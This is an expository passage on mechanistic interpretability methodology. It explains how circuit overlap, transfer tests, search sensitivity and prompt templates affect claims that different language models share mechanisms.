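An overlap of 0.25 between A's and B's circuits gives little reason to think that the model family matters, because two seeds of A differ almost as much. An overlap of 0.03 would be stronger evidence that it does. Circuit size also affects the overlap. If B's circuit had 300 connections and included all 100 of A's, the overlap would be only 0.33.

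The baseline overlap between circuits can be low. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search for circuits on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if this average is above 0.8.

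Changing the settings of the search reduced the overlap to 0.071 in one case, where the two circuits had six and nine connections and shared one. This is weak evidence that the settings matter, because both circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, and two circuits that don't work can differ for any reason. In another case the overlap was 0.086 between circuits that disagreed with the model on only about 20% of prompts, which is better evidence.

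Some of this variation comes from the approximations, so better methods can reduce it. CEAP, a scoring method from Wu and colleagues, gave overlaps at least as high as EAP-IG's on resampled prompts. But even with exact patching in GPT-2 small, effects varied from prompt to prompt, often with a standard deviation about half the average effect.

The number of different circuits found in a single model also depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied addition in Gemma 2 2B, dividing the problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each of the two numbers. For each type, Sun ranked all the model's connections by importance, then grouped types whose rankings correlated above a cutoff. A cutoff of 0.4 gave one group, 0.6 gave about five, and a cutoff close to 1 gave 64.

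Sun also found evidence that the differences matter. At a cutoff of 0.6, problems with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number, and swapping the two numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%. A difference in circuits accompanied by a difference in performance is more persuasive than a low correlation alone.

### Different circuits that do the same job

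Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. They gave a copying task to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. The rule is the same for rare and common words. They drew the words from each of four frequency bands and from a mixture of all four, and searched for a circuit three times for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

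The circuits differed by word frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 0.385 between circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands. The gap was similarly small in the other models but statistically reliable in all five. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger. Someone who compared only the lists of connections could report that these models have separate mechanisms for rare words.

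In transfer tests, however, connections found in only one condition also improved accuracy in the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues added these connections to the core found in all five conditions. Depending on the model, accuracy in the other conditions rose 81–97% as much as in the condition where they had found the connections. The connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

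The connections found in all five conditions recovered much less, between 14% and 71%. This is probably because the models have several usable routes and each search keeps a different selection of them. If so, the connections common to every search would form an incomplete circuit, even though every search found the same mechanism.

The researchers also swapped the models' activity at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activity at least 94% of the time. The rate was almost identical for swaps within a band. This test doesn't depend on the circuits, so a fault in the search for them can't explain the result.

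An apparent failure of transfer may reflect circuit size. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found with more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the rare-word circuits contain most of the connections in the common-word circuits. On a second task, matching verbs to their subjects, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Researchers should therefore test transfer in both directions, with circuits of similar size.

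The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide such differences. A strict evaluation keeps only the connections the search selected, while a looser one keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. For the core found in all five conditions, the looser evaluation raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, from about 12% to about 97%. Under the looser evaluation, an incomplete circuit can therefore look nearly complete and may pass a transfer test it should fail.

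Most of the circuits in the study would fail the 0.8 standard for stability, although they are interchangeable in use. Differences between two lists of connections are therefore not enough to establish different mechanisms. But the study compares conditions inside one model, where both circuits use the same list of connections, so it can't show that differences between Llama and Qwen are equally harmless.

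### When the wording changes the circuit

Changing a prompt's sentence template may affect the circuit more than changing the words that fill it. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts that asked GPT-2 small to match a verb to its subject. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Templates also affected the circuits on two other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

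Wu and colleagues conclude that the models use redundant algorithms, and that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible. But their main evidence is low overlap, and the copying experiment shows that circuits with little overlap can be interchangeable. Their result is compatible with the average overlap of 0.80 between paraphrased prompts in Méloux and colleagues' study of resampling, because that study did not paraphrase the verb task, and it compared circuits for whole datasets instead of single prompts.

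Transfer tests suggest that some of these differences are real. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared 136 pairs of task variants in three models:

| Did each circuit work on the other variant? | Pairs | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both did | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one did | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither did | 7 | 0.45 |

Overlap can't distinguish the pairs in the first row from those in the second. Transfer failed most clearly on prompts such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C", followed by a question about one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with questions about the first object reproduced 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. By contrast, circuits for continuing repeated sequences transferred in both directions in all nine pairs, which agrees with the copying experiment.

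If one model can use different circuits for different phrasings of a task, two models may look different only because researchers phrased the task differently. Using the same template in both does not fully solve this. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for the Mary-and-John task depend strongly on the order of the names in GPT-2, while in Pythia they depend more on the surrounding words. The two models could look similar on one template and different on another, so a comparison needs to report results for each of several templates.

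### Could the search have succeeded?

A failed search for a circuit is stronger evidence against a shared mechanism when the search is more likely to find circuits that exist. Suppose there is a 50% chance that model B has a circuit found in model A, and that the search never reports a circuit that isn't there. If the search finds existing circuits 95% of the time, a failure lowers the chance that B has the circuit to about 5%. If it finds them only 60% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to about 29%.

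A search can fail to find a circuit even in a model known to have one. In Pythia-1.4B, Bayat Makou and colleagues removed connections one at a time and found copying circuits with an average accuracy of 88%. EAP-IG, which ranks the connections and keeps the highest-scoring ones, reached 2% with the same number of connections and 60% with five times as many. A researcher who used only EAP-IG at the smaller size would have concluded that the model has no compact circuit for copying.

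They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where a single token at the start of the prompt determines which rule applies. One rule is to copy from the prompt, and the other is to answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads disrupted only copying, while removing MLP blocks disrupted only the memorized answers. So before searching for circuits, the researchers knew that these six models used different parts for the two rules.

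The search detected the difference in all six models. Repeated searches on the same rule gave an average overlap of 0.79 and almost perfect transfer. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected from their sizes alone, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This makes the negative result for word frequency more credible. However, the difference detected here, between attention heads and MLP blocks in four-layer models, was easy to find, and the same search could miss a subtler one in a large model.

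When comparing two models, researchers can check the search method by running it in the second model on a task whose mechanism there is already known, such as induction. If it finds that mechanism, the method can work in that model, but it might still miss a more complicated circuit or one with many backups.

Both models must also be able to do the task, which can be hard to establish. Xu reports that GPT-2 small does not solve the Mary-and-John task, since the right name was its top prediction only 13% of the time. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes the same model as nearly perfect when judged by logit difference. The disagreement is partly due to the different measures, because a model can prefer "Mary" to "John" while its top prediction is "the". But Xu also found that the model preferred the right name to the wrong one only 57% of the time, compared with more than 99% in the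 original study. So the prompts must also have mattered, unless one of the measurements is wrong.

### From weak evidence to strong

Evidence against a shared mechanism is stronger when it leaves fewer other explanations. The table lists six kinds, starting with the weakest.

| Evidence | What else could explain it | What it can refute |
|---|---|---|
| The important heads have different numbers | Head numbers are arbitrary | Only the claim that head numbers carry over |
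| The circuits overlap little | Noise, interchangeable connections or a poor pairing of parts | Nothing without baselines |
| The search fails in one model | An insensitive search, backup heads or the wrong unit | Nothing without a check that the search works there |
| The circuits differ more than those from different seeds, prompts and repeated runs | The same method with different parts | The claim that both models use the same parts |
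| A matched intervention works within each model but does not transfer between them | A poor translation of activity between the models | The claim that the tested parts are interchangeable |
| The proposed algorithms predict opposite answers on new inputs, and each model gives the answer predicted for it | Another part of the model may determine the answer on those inputs | The claim that both models use the same method for the task |

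A matched intervention makes the corresponding change in both models. For example, a researcher could take the signal that records the repeated name in model A, translate it into the directions that model B uses, and insert it in B. If B's answer doesn't change, the translation may be wrong. The failure is stronger evidence against universality if the same translation works for another behavior and inserting B's own signal changes the answer. In Zeng and colleagues' study of hybrid models, a block from Qwen worked inside Granite, so such tests can succeed even between model families.

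Prompts for which two proposed mechanisms predict opposite answers give stronger evidence because they test what the mechanisms do. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) provides suitable prompts for the Mary-and-John task. One prompt says that John and Mary went to a store, that Mary was happy, and that Mary was sitting on a bench. Its last sentence says that John gave a drink to someone, but stops before the name. A model that suppresses the most frequently repeated name should answer "John", because "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice. A model that avoids the subject of the last sentence, John, should answer "Mary".

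If model A answered "John" and model B answered "Mary" on many such prompts, it would be hard to argue that they use the same method. A researcher could strengthen the case by changing the relevant signal in each model and checking that the answer changes as predicted. Without that step, the researcher couldn't rule out that B uses A's method on ordinary prompts and switches to another on unusual ones.

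Whether this evidence counts against universality depends on the version of the claim. Strong universality concerns models with similar training, so a difference between Llama and Qwen doesn't contradict it. A better test is to compare two training runs of the same model that differ only in random seed. If their circuits differ more than the circuits found by repeated searches of one run, and the tests for interchangeable connections don't explain the difference, strong universality is false for that task.

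Weak universality is harder to refute because it allows the parts to vary between models. Only evidence that models use different methods counts against it, and that evidence applies only to the task studied. Almost any two methods also look the same if described vaguely enough. For example, every model that correctly predicts a name could be said to "find the right name and copy it". Researchers therefore need to state what counts as the same method before they compare models.

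One counterexample refutes a claim about every model, but testing a claim about most models requires a sample, and Trott points out that nobody has defined what a representative sample of language models would be.

The comparison of Qwen with Llama and Gemma on numbers includes no check that the method could have worked equally well in each model, so by these standards it counts as a failed search. The same is true of the contrast between localized and diffuse failures in Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

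### Evidence for universality needs the same tests

Two models can give the same answers using different methods, so shared behavior is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Finding similar circuits is better evidence, but the search can create the similarity. If a search method such as EAP-IG selects mostly MLP blocks in every model, circuits for any task will look alike. To check for this, researchers can use the same search to find circuits for unrelated tasks and compare them. If the name-completion circuits in two models are no more alike than one model's name-completion circuit and the other's addition circuit, their similarity is not evidence that the models complete names in the same way.

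Wu and colleagues give an example of why this control matters. In models trained with few nonzero weights, circuits for different templates of the same task overlapped more as the weights became sparser, but the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a comparable amount. The increase within a task may therefore mean that the sparser models reused the same neurons for more purposes, rather than that sparse training merged several circuits into one.

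Pooling many prompts can also produce a false match between models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* ran a single search on a mixture of addition problems and questions about objects in boxes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting circuit reproduced 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on the box questions. Circuits found for each task alone failed on the other task, but together they contained about 98% of the mixed circuit's connections. If one model used method 1 for active sentences and method 2 for passive ones, and another model did the reverse, a search on a mixture of both could return matching circuits even though the models use different methods for every sentence.

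According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the study of prompt-specific circuits found that a name mover head can keep its general role while carrying entirely different signals for different templates. Matching heads by role would miss these differences in signals.

Pooling results from models of different sizes can create patterns that don't exist within any of them. Across all five Pythia models, the share of connections common to every condition correlated at 0.96 with relative circuit size, but within single models the average correlation was 0.01. Reporting only the pooled figure could make a difference between models look like a pattern within each one.

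The tests that can best show a difference between models can also provide the strongest evidence for universality. If an intervention transfers between separately trained models and a random or mismatched one fails, the result is hard to explain unless the models share part of a mechanism. A shared error that researchers predicted is also more informative than a shared right answer. If two models answered "John" to the prompt in which Mary sits on a bench, that would support a common rule of suppressing the most repeated name, because most other methods would give "Mary".
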